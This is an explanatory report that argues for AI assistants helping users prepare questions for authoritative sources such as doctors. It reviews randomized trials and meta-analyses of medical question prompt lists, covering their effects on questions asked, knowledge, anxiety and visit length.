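# Assistants that strengthen users' questioning instead of supplying answers

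## What does it mean to help people ask instead of answering them?

Question support is help with forming, choosing and ordering questions that a person will then ask someone or something else. Reference librarians give it, and so does a friend who helps someone prepare questions for a meeting with a lawyer. AI assistants can give it too, though people mostly seek and get answers from them. The closest randomized evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent more than three decades studying lists of questions for patients to take to their doctors.

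A medical example also shows the difference. Suppose a woman opens her clinic's website on a Friday evening and finds a new blood result, an eGFR of 54, flagged as low. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is an estimate of how much the kidneys filter each minute, based on the level of creatinine, a waste product. She has never had the test before and her appointment is ten days away, so she asks an AI assistant what the number means.

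A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults found that 20% use chatbots to help understand lab results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). According to Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*, American law now requires immediate online access to results, so patients often see them before a doctor has discussed them.

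The assistant could interpret the result for her, explaining that 54 falls between 45 and 59, which NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, calls a mild to moderate reduction. It could add that this range corresponds to stage 3a of chronic kidney disease, and that the disease never gets worse in many people. The NICE guideline supports each statement, but the reply could still mislead her badly because she may not have chronic kidney disease. To diagnose it from eGFR alone, NICE requires two readings below 60, at least 90 days apart, and she has only one.

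The other reply gives her four questions for the doctor and says why each matters:

1. *When should I repeat the test?* NICE recommends a repeat within two weeks for an adult with a first reading below 60.
2. *Could something I ate or took have lowered the number?* Patients should eat no meat in the 12 hours before the blood test, and in people with kidney disease a short course of anti-inflammatory painkillers can reduce filtration for a while.
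3. *Does the estimate suit my build?* Creatinine comes from muscle, so the formula makes a muscular person's kidneys look worse than they are.
4. *Do I need a urine test for protein?* Within the same 45-to-59 band, NICE puts the risk of bad outcomes anywhere from moderate to very high, depending on how much of the protein albumin leaks into the urine.

The second reply also contains a lot of medical knowledge. Writing question 2 requires knowing that meat matters, and a careful interpreter would have mentioned all four points anyway. But the first reply has the assistant decide the answer, so if it is wrong, the patient is left with a false belief. The second leaves that decision to the doctor, so a pointless question takes up only a minute of the appointment, though a missing question can have much worse consequences. Wrong interpretations take up consultation time as well. Robert Wachter,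 a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, complained to Scientific American of spending the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice.

Real assistants both help people ask questions and answer questions themselves. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe a visit-preparation agent they built at Google, which writes a prioritized list of questions and also explains medical concepts. Anthropic describes the proper health use of its Claude models as "helping people prepare for conversations with their doctors, not replacing them", but Claude interpreted a scan at the request of the patient whose story opens the Scientific American article.

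### Question support and the Socratic assistant

People often confuse question support with Socratic assistance, where the assistant asks the user questions so that the user reasons towards an answer. The name comes from Plato's dialogues, where Socrates questions people about their own beliefs until they see what follows from them.

Tutoring is the obvious application. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT setting that offers students hints and guiding questions instead of outright answers. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to tutor this way and checked how often it named the concept the student was meant to find. In philosophy, Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) argues that AI can improve people morally only if it builds their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves.

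In all of these, the user is supposed to reach the answer from their own knowledge and reasoning. That works for algebra, and perhaps for a moral dilemma. It would do little for the woman with the blood result. Good questions might remind her that she took ibuprofen all week, but she can't work out how much albumin is in her urine without a test.

A tutor that withholds an answer normally has it and holds back for the student's benefit. An assistant can help users ask better questions even when it has no trustworthy answer to give, which is a large part of the case for offering this kind of support.

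Experiments on Socratic assistants measure how well people reason or whether they catch bad advice, while experiments on question lists measure communication between patients and doctors, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The word "Socratic" doesn't reliably distinguish the two. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) uses it for a third kind of assistant, which questions users to find out what they want it to do.

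### What makes a source authoritative

Question support requires an authoritative source to ask, meaning a person, document or procedure that is more reliable on the question than the assistant and that people can hold to account for its answer.

The kidney case has a person, a document and a procedure: the doctor, the NICE guideline and the repeat blood test. MedlinePlus' *How to Understand Your Lab Results*, a US government page for patients, explains that healthy people commonly get results outside the normal range, and that food, medicines and hard exercise can all shift a reading. A doctor reads the number alongside other information about the patient, whereas the assistant has only what she thought to type in. NICE dates its recommendations and publishes the evidence reviews behind many of them, so critics can find and challenge the reasoning. For the blood test, NICE wants laboratories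 to take part in a national scheme that assesses their quality from outside.

Reliability here is relative to both the question and the assistant. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which language models matched or beat clinicians at diagnosis, on benchmarks and in simulated consultations. So on a general question about how kidneys work, a hurried family doctor may well be less reliable than the assistant. But to find out what is happening in this particular woman's kidneys, the doctor can examine her, look up her old results and order the urine test, which the assistant in her browser can't do.

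Accountability can change too. Doctors are accountable partly because they can lose their licences. Wachter has suggested that some models might eventually go through board certification as physicians do, which would move the line between assistant and authoritative source. Many sources are reliable or accountable but not both. A friend who is a nephrologist is reliable but has no duty to her, and an official helpline can be accountable and still wrong. Sending someone to such a source with an excellent list of questions may not help them much.

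### The question prompt list

The best-studied form of question support is the question prompt list (sometimes called a question prompt sheet), a list of possible questions that a patient receives before a consultation. *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists* (Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues, 2023) covers 57 studies of these lists, including 31 randomized trials and 35 studies about cancer. The lists had between 9 and 191 questions, except for a few that had three.

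*Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 2001) includes the full text of a typical short question list. The one-page list has 17 questions for people about to meet a cancer specialist for the first time. Some are obvious, such as "What treatment will I need?" Others are harder to say aloud, such as "Will my sexual life be affected?" or "What will the outcome be? Will I get better?" The last question on the list is about services that help people cope, which a patient might not know exist. The instructions suggest that patients tick the questions they want to ask, add others in the blank space, and use the sheet as a checklist during the visit.

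Such lists grew out of attempts to coach patients, notably a 1977 study by the health researcher Debra Roter in which general-practice patients had a short session encouraging them to ask questions. *Patient Participation in the Cancer Consultation* (Butow et al., 1994) tested a printed sheet with 142 cancer patients, and the 2001 list descends from that sheet.

Coaching is meant to make someone better at asking questions, while a list provides questions that other people have already found worth asking. For example, Clayton, Butow and colleagues (2003) based the palliative care list in *Asking questions can help* on focus groups and interviews with 19 patients, 24 carers and 22 health professionals. A newly diagnosed patient has no other easy way to learn from their experience.

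Ramlakhan and colleagues explain that a decision aid helps patients weigh their values and preferences when making a choice, whereas a prompt list can cover anything that worries them. Sansoni, Grootemaat and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Question Prompt Lists in Health Care*, distinguish prepared lists from those that patients write themselves after someone suggests it. An AI assistant blurs this distinction because it can draft a list from what the patient has just told it.

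Trials also differ in what the doctor does with the list. Endorsement means the clinician openly encourages the patient to use it, sometimes going through every question. In the 2001 trial, some doctors followed a written protocol for doing this, and the others consulted as usual.

### How a list is supposed to help

Nobody hands out question lists because they want more questions in the world. The hope is that questions lead, by several steps, to better decisions:

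1. The patient notices a gap in what she knows.
2. She asks about it.
3. The doctor answers well.
4. She understands the answer and remembers it.
5. She decides better.

A list acts directly on the first link. It probably helps with the second too, since a patient who sees a printed question about sex or death learns that other people ask it. The rest depends a lot on the doctor and the patient's memory. The chain can break early. Sansoni and colleagues cite studies in which patients identified a question but did not ask it, or asked it and got no answer.

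Researchers can measure any of these links, but they have mostly measured the middle ones. For the second, they count the questions in audio recordings of the consultation. For the third, they count the pieces of information the doctor gives, although this is a poor measure of whether the answers were good. For the fourth, Brown and colleagues telephoned patients within ten days and compared what they remembered with what the doctor had said. Few studies have looked at decisions. Many trials also record anxiety, satisfaction and visit length, which matter to patients and clinics but are not links in the chain.

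Success at one step does not show success at the next, and the benefit can shrink quickly along the way. In a made-up example, a list raises the number of patients who ask about repeating the test from 50 in 100 to 75. Doctors answer 70% of those questions well, patients retain 70% of the good answers, and 70% of the retained answers lead to a better decision. The 25 extra questions then yield between eight and nine better decisions. That may still justify handing out a sheet of paper, but treating every extra question as a patient who was better off would overstate the benefit about threefold.

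A list of questions can also help without increasing the number of questions a patient asks. A doctor who sees the list on the patient's lap may cover everything on it before the patient speaks, and the patient would still have learned more. A trial that finds no increase in questions has therefore not shown that the list was useless.

### Reading the trials

Brown and colleagues ran a randomized trial, using a computer-generated table of random numbers to decide which of their 318 patients received the sheet. Patients who would look for such a list themselves probably ask more questions anyway, so comparing them with patients who wouldn't could make the sheet seem more effective than it is. Random allocation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too big to be explained by luck is probably caused by the sheet. This works less well with small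 numbers, such as the nine doctors whom the trial also randomly assigned to endorse the sheet or not.

Trials of question lists do not all measure the same thing on the same scale, so reviewers often convert results into a standardized mean difference: the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals vary. When planning their trial, Brown and colleagues assumed that patients ask 5.5 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and hoped that the sheet would raise the average to 7.5. The standardized difference is

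(7.5 − 5.5) / 4.5 ≈ 0.44

which they rounded to 0.5. By convention 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. If the counts followed a bell curve, 0.44 would mean that the average patient with a sheet asked more questions than about two thirds of the patients without one.

A trial also needs more patients to detect a smaller effect. Brown and colleagues calculated that they needed 80 per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference they hoped for. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 400 per group. If an effect shrinks to a third of its size by the end of the chain, a trial needs about nine times as many patients to detect it there. Small trials can therefore detect changes in asking but have almost no chance of detecting changes in decisions.

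A standardized difference also counts every question equally, though some matter more than others. Brown and colleagues say that one question about prognosis, the likely course of the disease, is arguably enough to get the patient the information she needs.

This report uses some terms from AI research as well as medical ones. Over-reliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The woman would be over-relying if she took her single reading for a diagnosis. Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own beliefs, including whom to trust and why. Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided, such as a proof too long for anyone to read or a large program that another AI wrote.

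## Do question prompt lists change what patients ask and learn?

Patients who get a question prompt list ask slightly more questions and ask about different things. It is much less clear that they learn more, and hardly anyone has checked whether they make better decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many trials and give more weight to the more precise ones. The best known, *Interventions before consultations to help patients address their information needs* (Kinnersley, Edwards and colleagues, 2008), covers 33 randomized trials with 8,244 patients. It is a shorter version of *Interventions before healthcare consultations for helping patients get the information they require*, from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The search for trials ended in September 2006, so later ones are missing.

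In 25 of the trials, patients received written material such as a question list, sometimes along with coaching. Most of the other trials used coaching alone. The averages therefore describe help with asking questions in general. Most patients got that help in the waiting room just before the visit.

| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Standardized mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
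| Questions asked | 14 | 2,020 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| Satisfaction | 17 | 3,316 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Anxiety after the visit | 6 | 809 | −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.06 |
| Length of visit | 13 | 3,406 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 378 | −0.34 | −0.94 to 0.25 |

A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. When it includes zero, chance alone could explain the result, and researchers call the result not statistically significant. Only the intervals in the first two rows exclude zero.

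### How many more questions?

An effect of 0.27 is small, about three fifths of the 0.44 that Brown and colleagues hoped for when they planned their 2001 trial.

What it means in questions depends on how much patients vary. Of the 14 trials behind the 0.27, by far the largest took place in Indonesian family planning clinics, where the standard deviation was about 6.5 questions. There, the pooled effect would mean

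0.27 × 6.5 ≈ 1.8 extra questions.

In a few other trials the standard deviation was only about 2, so the same effect would be half a question. Gains in the 14 trials ranged from 0.3 to 4 questions, with a median of one. So one or two extra questions per visit is a fair guess.

Another way to picture the effect is to pick one patient who had help and one who didn't, both at random. If question counts followed a bell curve, the patient with help would ask more with probability

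Φ(0.27 / √2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point, and the √2 is there because both patients vary. A useless list would give 50%.

Counts of patients' questions are usually lopsided, or skewed, because nobody can ask fewer than zero and a few patients ask dozens. In the 2001 trial by Brown and colleagues, the median was 9 questions but the mean was about 11. Cochrane's handbook for reviewers gives a rough check for skew, which is to divide the mean by the standard deviation. For a quantity that can't go below zero, a ratio under 2 suggests skew and a ratio under 1 is strong evidence of it. The ratio is under 2 in the control groups of 13 of the 14 trials, and under 1 in six of those. According to the handbook, skewed data can mislead when trials are small. Twelve of these 14 had fewer than 100 patients in the intervention group, so the 58% is only a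 rough figure.

When question counts are skewed, the average also doesn't show who benefits. An average gain of one question could mean that every patient asks one more, or that one talkative patient in ten asks ten more. The first would be much better, since patients who would otherwise have said nothing probably have the most to gain. *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of 60 cancer patients in which 27 of the 40 with a prompt sheet asked at least one question about prognosis, against 9 of the 20 without. This is weak evidence that the gain is spread across patients, as chance could explain the difference.

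The increase in questions appears to be real, although only six of the 17 trials that counted questions found a significant one. Most of the trials were small. Among the 14 that Kinnersley and colleagues could pool, only the Indonesian trial, with 384 patients per group, came close to the size needed to detect an effect of 0.2. All 14 estimates were positive, and they varied no more than would be expected by chance.

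The true effect could still be somewhat smaller. Only four of the 33 trials gave good evidence that staff couldn't foresee which group the next patient would join. Researchers recorded the consultations in 18 trials, but only seven of those used raters who didn't know which patients had received help. The review also covers only published trials, and trials that find no effect are less likely to be published. But dropping the trials with clearly inadequate concealment of group assignments lowered the average only from 0.27 to 0.26.

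The average effect was 0.42 for written material and 0.36 for coaching, both higher than the overall 0.27. This is probably because of the Indonesian trial, which combined a list with coaching and found an effect of 0.21. That trial has 39% of the weight in the overall average, but neither subgroup can include it, because its 768 women outnumber all the patients in either one. I would not take 0.42 as the effect of a list on its own, because it comes from six trials with 563 patients in total.

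*Exploring Communication Dynamics Between Patients and Healthcare Providers in Oncology* (2025) suggests that encouraging patients to prepare their own questions works better than giving them a set list. That may be right, but it relies on very few trials. In the older and larger pool of trials, coaching, which often involves working out one's own questions, did no better than paper lists.

### Does a list need instructions?

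The newer meta-analysis *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers only cancer and excludes trials that combined the lists with communication training. It includes 14 trials with 2,678 patients. In the nine trials that counted questions, the average effect was 0.24, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.48. This is close to the older estimate but much less certain.

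Han and colleagues then divided the trials by whether the list came with instructions. Lists "with instructions" raised the number of questions by 0.31 (0.10 to 0.52), while lists alone had no significant effect. They therefore recommend giving patients instructions with the list. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weaker than these results suggest.

The overall result for questions is fragile. When Han and colleagues recalculated it with one trial left out at a time, removing any one of six trials changed the conclusion. This is expected, since the interval for the overall result starts at zero.

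Also, a significant result in one group of trials but not the other doesn't show that the two groups differ. A real effect can miss significance because the trials are small or their results scattered. In the same meta-analysis, patients rated the material as significantly more helpful when they got a list alone but not when they got one with instructions, and few people would conclude from this that instructions make a list less helpful.

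The meaning of "with instructions" is also unclear. The label covers trials where staff explained the list to patients and trials where doctors endorsed it. Yet Han and colleagues classify the 2001 trial as "list only", although doctors worked through the sheet with 81 of the 160 patients who had one. They also classify as "list only" an Iranian trial in which staff phoned patients to remind them to use the list. They count a Japanese trial as "with instructions" because researchers told patients to read the material before the visit, but they don't count a trial that gave patients 15 minutes to read and consider the list.

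Sorting the trials better would not obviously strengthen the case for instructions. In the 2001 trial, patients asked about 11 questions each whether they had no sheet, a sheet alone, or a sheet and a doctor who endorsed it. Moving the endorsed patients into the group where they belong would lower the 0.31. Moving the Japanese trial out might raise it again, since that trial found no significant increase. The 0.31 is roughly the average for trials where someone did slightly more than hand over a sheet, so a clinic can't use it to work out which extra step matters.

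Other reviews give only partial support. Sansoni, Grootemaat and Duncan (2015), in *Question prompt lists in health consultations*, reviewed 42 studies and found "some evidence" that a list endorsed by the doctor increases the total number of questions patients ask.

Question lists appear to have a much larger effect in advanced cancer, though results varied widely between trials. A 2024 meta-analysis of trials in these patients found that lists increased the number of questions by 0.73 standard deviations (0.28 to 1.18). With an effect of that size, a patient with a list would ask more questions than a patient without one about 70% of the time. Patients' anxiety and quality of life did not improve. Cochrane's *How can communication about the end of life* (2022) reviewed eight trials of various ways to help patients, families and staff talk, including question lists, but could not establish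 whether patients asked more questions.

### What patients ask about

One of the clearer effects of question lists is a change in the topics patients ask about, which counting their questions doesn't capture. Keinki, Momberg and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of question prompt lists for cancer patients on communication*, reviewed ten randomized trials of lists used without other help. They found limited effects on communication overall, but the topics discussed did change. Sansoni and colleagues likewise found that patients asked more questions about particular subjects, such as prognosis.

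The 2001 trial shows how a total can hide this. Questions about prognosis rose from about 0.8 per patient without a sheet to 1.2 with one, while questions about treatment fell from 5.5 to 4.8. In a meta-analysis of question counts, that trial would count as a failure. I think it's closer to a success, since many people find it hard to ask how long they have to live, and doctors are likely to discuss treatment anyway. But the shift has a downside if visits are short and the list crowds out something the patient needed to know.

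This also gives whoever writes the list some control over the conversation. A list with six questions about side effects and none about cost will probably produce more talk about side effects.

### Do patients learn more?

Patients can learn from their questions only if the doctor answers them. Sansoni and colleagues found some evidence that doctors give more information when patients have a list, but nobody seems to have calculated a pooled estimate of this effect.

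The average effect on knowledge across five trials was −0.34, which is weak evidence that helping people ask questions leaves them knowing less. Cochrane's summary for the public mentions "a possible reduction in patient knowledge". The interval runs from a large loss to a small gain, and the negative average comes entirely from two of the trials.

The more extreme of those two trials, with an estimate of −1.63, involved 45 patients with stomach or duodenal ulcers. One group had coaching in how to ask questions, while the control group reviewed ulcer disease with a member of staff. The control patients then scored 16.8 on average for knowledge, against 11.7 for the coached patients. Because the control patients had just been taught about ulcers, we can learn very little from this difference about what the coaching did. In the other trial, at a Dutch heart clinic, the control patients got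 an information booklet.

Without these two trials, the estimate becomes positive. Kinnersley and colleagues report it as −0.26 in the text but +0.17 (−0.09 to 0.43) in a table note. The three remaining trials average 0.17, so the −0.26 looks like a mistake.

Even the 0.17 probably underestimates the effect of question lists, because the control patients in all five trials got some kind of information or teaching, such as a booklet about heart disease, a discussion of diabetes or a lesson on controlling cancer pain. None of the trials compared a list with nothing, which is the comparison that a clinic currently giving patients nothing would want.

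Later reviews haven't settled whether the lists help patients learn more. The Cochrane reviewers who looked at end-of-life communication found, with low certainty from four studies, that the interventions may have little or no effect on knowledge. The Italian Medical Oncology Association's guideline, *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, cites a review in which patients recalled more of what the doctor had said in two of four trials, in both cases when the doctor endorsed the list. Ramlakhan and colleagues' table of 57 studies lists knowledge as an outcome for only seven. They also record a gain in knowledge in the Dutch heart trial, whereas Kinnersley and colleagues record a loss. Presumably the two teams relied on different measures, which is another reason not to rely on any single number.

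### Anxiety, satisfaction and time

The pooled results suggest that question prompt lists increase patients' anxiety only slightly, if at all, though doctors sometimes worry that questions about death and relapse will frighten people.

Kinnersley and colleagues found three usable trials that measured anxiety just before the visit. Two recorded a drop of four or five points and the third a rise of four, so the average change of −1.56 points (−7.10 to 3.97) means little. After the visit there was no significant difference. Han and colleagues included more trials, but only of cancer patients, and found a small rise in anxiety of 0.12 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.22), or about one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Leaving out either of two trials changes that conclusion.

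The reviews also differ on timing. Han and colleagues found the rise about a week after patients used the list and no significant change at other times. Keinki and colleagues found weak signs of a rise shortly before and after the visit, possibly followed by a fall.

A rise in anxiety isn't always a harm. Kinnersley and colleagues point out that the answer to a question may be worrying. A patient who asks whether her cancer has spread and learns that it has will be more anxious than one who never asked, but she may still be glad she asked. It would be a harm if the list upset people who then got no answer, but average anxiety scores can't distinguish the two cases.

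Patients' satisfaction with the visit barely changes. An effect of 0.09 means that a patient with help would be more satisfied than one without about 53% of the time, and Han and colleagues found no significant gain. Patients do seem to like the lists themselves. Across six trials, they rated the material as more helpful than what the control group got, by 0.48 (0.16 to 0.81). Keinki and colleagues also report that patients consistently prefer lists to ordinary information sheets.

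Visits might get slightly longer. For written material alone, the increase was significant, at 0.13 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.21). That is half a minute in a general practice where visit lengths have a standard deviation of about four minutes, and just under two minutes in the 2001 cancer trial, where the standard deviation was 13 minutes. The overall average of 0.10 is heavily influenced by an American trial in which visits ran nine minutes longer. That trial randomized doctors instead of patients, so some of the gap may reflect slower doctors, and without it the average falls to 0.05. According to Cochrane's summary, help given some time before the visit didn't lengthen it. An extra half minute is worthwhile if it leads to a useful question, but it would add up to 15 minutes a day for a doctor with 30 patients.

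### What the trials rarely measure

Ramlakhan and colleagues report that 50 of the 57 studies they reviewed found at least one benefit. This is a low bar, because many studies measured several outcomes, including patients' confidence about asking, and an improvement in any of them was enough. They also didn't assess the quality of the studies, which reviews of this type don't require. Few of the studies deliberately looked for harms.

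A bigger problem is that the most common outcome, the number of questions, is a poor measure of their quality. Sorting questions by topic helps a bit, but two questions about treatment can still differ greatly in how much the patient needs the answer. In 2007, Cochrane's reviewers suggested that researchers study whether question quality improves. In 2023, Ramlakhan and colleagues found that most studies still counted questions.

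Researchers give even less attention to whether the answers are correct. Recall tests usually score patients against what the doctor said, so a patient who perfectly remembers a wrong answer gets full marks. This may be tolerable when an experienced oncologist is discussing a common cancer, but the quality of the answers limits how useful a question list can be.

The available measures of decision-making mostly concern how patients feel about deciding. Han and colleagues found an improvement of 0.33 (0.09 to 0.56) in shared decision-making from two trials, and lists with instructions raised patients' confidence in their ability to decide by 0.45 (0.19 to 0.71). But in a 2021 review, Yazdani found only two trials that used OPTION 12, a scale on which observers rate how far a doctor involves the patient, and neither showed a significant effect. Patients may feel more involved without their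 doctors behaving differently, and they can also feel very confident about a bad decision.

Researchers could also measure decisions directly, though this would be harder. For the woman with the low kidney reading, they could check whether she had a repeat test within two weeks and a urine test for protein, as the guideline recommends. For a choice between cancer treatments, they could check whether the patient understood the main risks and whether the choice fitted what the patient said mattered most. Such a trial would need to be far larger than most of those above, since effects shrink at each step between asking questions and making a decision.

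## Why did some question lists work and others fail?

Question lists had a small effect on average, but results varied widely between trials. In one trial, palliative care patients who got a list asked more than twice as many questions as those who didn't. In another, a list mailed to older people considering major surgery made no measurable difference.

The usual explanation is that lists work when doctors encourage patients to use them. This is plausible, and a clinic loses little by acting on it. But only one of the main trials tested encouragement separately from the list, and it randomized just nine doctors.

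### From coaching to paper

Roter's 1977 study used coaching without a list. Among 250 general-practice patients, those who had a short session with a psychologist asked an average of 2.2 questions, compared with 1.2 in the control group. Brown and colleagues (1999) explain that the coaching took considerable resources and led to more negative exchanges between patients and doctors. Nobody had involved the doctors, who may not have welcomed the extra questions.

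In 1994, Butow and colleagues used a printed sheet instead of a coach, again without involving the doctor. Patients who got the sheet didn't ask more questions in total than those who didn't, but more of them asked about prognosis (35% versus 16%).

In the 1999 trial, two oncologists endorsed the sheet and, towards the end of the visit, went through its topics and asked for questions on each. Their patients asked a median of 15 questions, compared with 8.5 in ordinary consultations. A third group got the endorsed sheet plus coaching, in which they wrote their own questions, discussed what stopped them from asking, and rehearsed with a researcher who played the doctor. They asked a median of 13.

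The trial by Brown and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit from coaching, although they concluded that coaching added nothing and thought it unlikely that the trial was too small to detect a benefit. They had planned for a standard deviation of 4 questions, but the spread in the two groups suggests about 13. The middle half of the coached patients, for example, asked from 8 to almost 28 questions. With 20 patients per group, a trial can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 12 questions in this case.

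The 1999 trial also couldn't show whether the sheet or the doctor's endorsement made the difference, because every patient with a sheet got both.

### The trial that randomized doctors

Brown and colleagues tried to separate the two in a 2001 trial that randomized both patients and doctors. Patients in the sheet group got the 1999 sheet 15 to 20 minutes before their first visit, and doctors were assigned to be either passive or proactive.

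Passive doctors consulted as usual, without knowing which patients had a sheet. Proactive doctors knew, and they told those patients that asking questions was important, promised to answer as well as they could, and went through every question on the sheet. They were trained in this protocol and got feedback after five consultations. They were supposed to consult as usual with patients who had no sheet.

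| | No sheet | Sheet, passive doctor | Sheet, proactive doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 158 | 79 | 81 |
| Questions per patient | 11.1 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Average visit | 32.1 min | 34.4 min | 28.5 min |
| Information recalled | not significantly different from either sheet group | 44% | 52% |
| Median anxiety after the visit (scale of 20 to 80) | 32 | 37 | 31 |

Although the total didn't change, 48% of patients with a sheet asked at least one question about prognosis, compared with 39% of those without. Doctors also gave patients with a sheet slightly more information about prognosis, a median of five items instead of four.

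The evidence for a difference in asking about prognosis is not very strong. The difference was barely significant, and it fell just short of significance in an analysis that accounted for patients' age, education, occupation and stage of disease. The researchers also compared nine categories of question. If the sheet had no effect, nine independent tests would still give at least one significant result 37% of the time. But there was reason to single out prognosis, since the 1994 trial had already found the same difference and the 1999 trial showed a tendency in the same direction.

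Even so, 30% of all the patients wanted more information about prognosis after the visit, and neither the sheet nor the endorsement reduced patients' unmet need for information.

The doctor's endorsement seemed to have a much larger effect. Brown and colleagues found that, among oncology patients who had a sheet, those whose doctor used it proactively had shorter visits, remembered more and were less anxious than those whose doctor was passive, though the difference in anxiety had gone a week later.

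However, endorsement did not lead patients to ask more questions in the only direct test, perhaps because the doctors answered some questions before patients could ask them. This result does not support the common claim that endorsement increases question-asking.

### The problem with nine doctors

The comparison between patients with and without a sheet was randomized, with about 160 people in each group. The comparison between proactive and passive doctors had four doctors in one group and five in the other, so any other difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of endorsement.

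One such difference is specialty. Four of the nine were radiation oncologists, whose visits averaged 23.3 minutes, while the five medical oncologists averaged 38.9. Visits with a sheet were 5.9 minutes shorter when the doctor was proactive. Specialty alone would produce that gap if the share of patients seeing a radiation oncologist were higher in the proactive group by

5.9 / 15.6 ≈ 0.38,

or 38 percentage points. That sounds like a lot, but with nine doctors it isn't. If the proactive group had three radiation and two medical oncologists, the passive group would have one and three. Assuming that all the doctors saw equally many patients, the shares would be 60% and 25%, which is nearly enough. Simple random assignment would produce an imbalance at least that large, in that direction, between 17% and 36% of the time, depending on which group had five doctors. Brown and colleagues do not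 report how the specialties were split.

The average visit lengths fit this explanation well. Visits averaged 31.4 minutes for patients with a sheet (both groups combined) and 32.1 minutes for patients without one. We would expect roughly this result if neither the sheet nor the endorsement had any effect and the proactive doctors were quicker. We would also expect it if the sheet lengthened visits and endorsement shortened them by more.

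Statistical tests should allow for the fact that patients of the same doctor resemble each other, but the tests in the 2001 trial treated all patients as independent. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between doctors. Specialty alone accounts for nearly 40% of the variation in visit length, and each doctor saw about 18 patients with a sheet. The divisor is therefore about 7.5, so for visit length these 160 patients provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

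The researchers could have avoided this problem by comparing the same doctors' visits with and without endorsement, since each proactive doctor also saw patients without a sheet. They made such comparisons for the number of questions, to check that doctors kept to their usual practice when they were supposed to, but reported none for visit length, recall or anxiety.

The evidence on recall is also weak. If endorsement had no effect, chance would produce a gap of eight percentage points or more about 4% of the time, and this figure doesn't account for differences between doctors. A further analysis found the benefit only in men, which nobody had predicted. All patients also got a tape of their visit within a week, and some listened to it before the recall interview.

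The anxiety result is harder to attribute to the doctors. Patients without a sheet saw both kinds of doctor, so if the proactive doctors just had calmer patients, those without a sheet should have scored about halfway between 31 and 37. They scored 32, close to the patients whose doctor went through the sheet. This suggests that a list of worrying questions may upset patients a little if nobody discusses it with them.

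### A long list that worked and a short one that didn't

*Randomized controlled trial of a prompt list to help advanced cancer patients* (2007) tested Clayton and colleagues' 112-question palliative care list with 174 patients of 15 Australian doctors. The doctors endorsed the list during the consultation. Patients in the control group received neither the list nor the endorsement.

Patients with the list asked 2.3 times as many questions as those without it (1.7 to 3.2), and the ratio was the same for questions about prognosis. End-of-life issues came up more often (30% against 10%), and fewer patients were left wanting information about the future. Visits took 38 minutes instead of 31. Anxiety and satisfaction did not differ. The coders who counted the questions did not know which patients had the list, which makes the result more credible.

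A 2020 trial tested a much shorter list with 446 Americans aged 60 or over who were considering major surgery. Before the visit, patients in the intervention group received a brochure by post with 11 questions developed by patients and relatives. A letter of endorsement from the surgeon came with it. The trial involved 40 surgeons, and the timing of the visit determined whether a patient got the brochure.

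The trial found no significant effect on patients' questions, their confidence in dealing with doctors, their well-being or their regret about treatment. Relatives' scores for concerns and well-being differed significantly between the groups, but they changed more under usual care.

Some patients may not have read the brochure. Among those who clearly had, the odds of asking about risks were 2.4 times as high as under usual care (1.04 to 5.59). This result did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for significance, and the comparison was no longer randomized.

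Low use can still explain part of a weak result. *Question prompt lists and endorsement of question‐asking support patients* (Tracy, Ayre and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which at most half of the patients offered a list used it. If half of the patients ignore a list and get nothing from it, the average effect across all patients is half the effect on those who use it.

Although each trial can show whether its own package worked, comparing the two can't show which part of the package mattered. The doctor's in-person endorsement may explain why the palliative list worked when a list endorsed by a surgeon's letter did not. The surgical researchers drew a similar lesson, concluding that communication may be hard to change without working directly on how clinicians communicate. But the palliative list was also ten times as long, and its patients were terminally ill and seeing doctors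 who specialize in talking about what lies ahead, whereas the surgical patients had an operation to decide on. The trials also took place in different countries, more than a decade apart.

### Endorsement without a list

*Helpfulness of Question Prompt Sheet for Patient-Physician Communication* (Arthur, Pawate and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that was nearly the reverse of the 2001 experiment. It kept the doctors' encouragement the same and changed only the handout. Half an hour before a first palliative care visit at a Texas cancer centre, 63 patients got a page with 25 questions, and 67 got a page of general information about palliative care. The doctors did not know which page a patient had. The researchers wanted the doctors to invite questions from every patient, and either explain why questions matter or repeat the invitation.

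The two groups did not differ significantly in the number or types of questions they asked. They also rated the pages about equally helpful (7.2 and 7.1 out of 10). Patients with the question list rated it higher for making them think of new questions (7.0 against 5.3). Among the 47 who came back a month later and tried both pages, 24 preferred the question list and 7 the information sheet.

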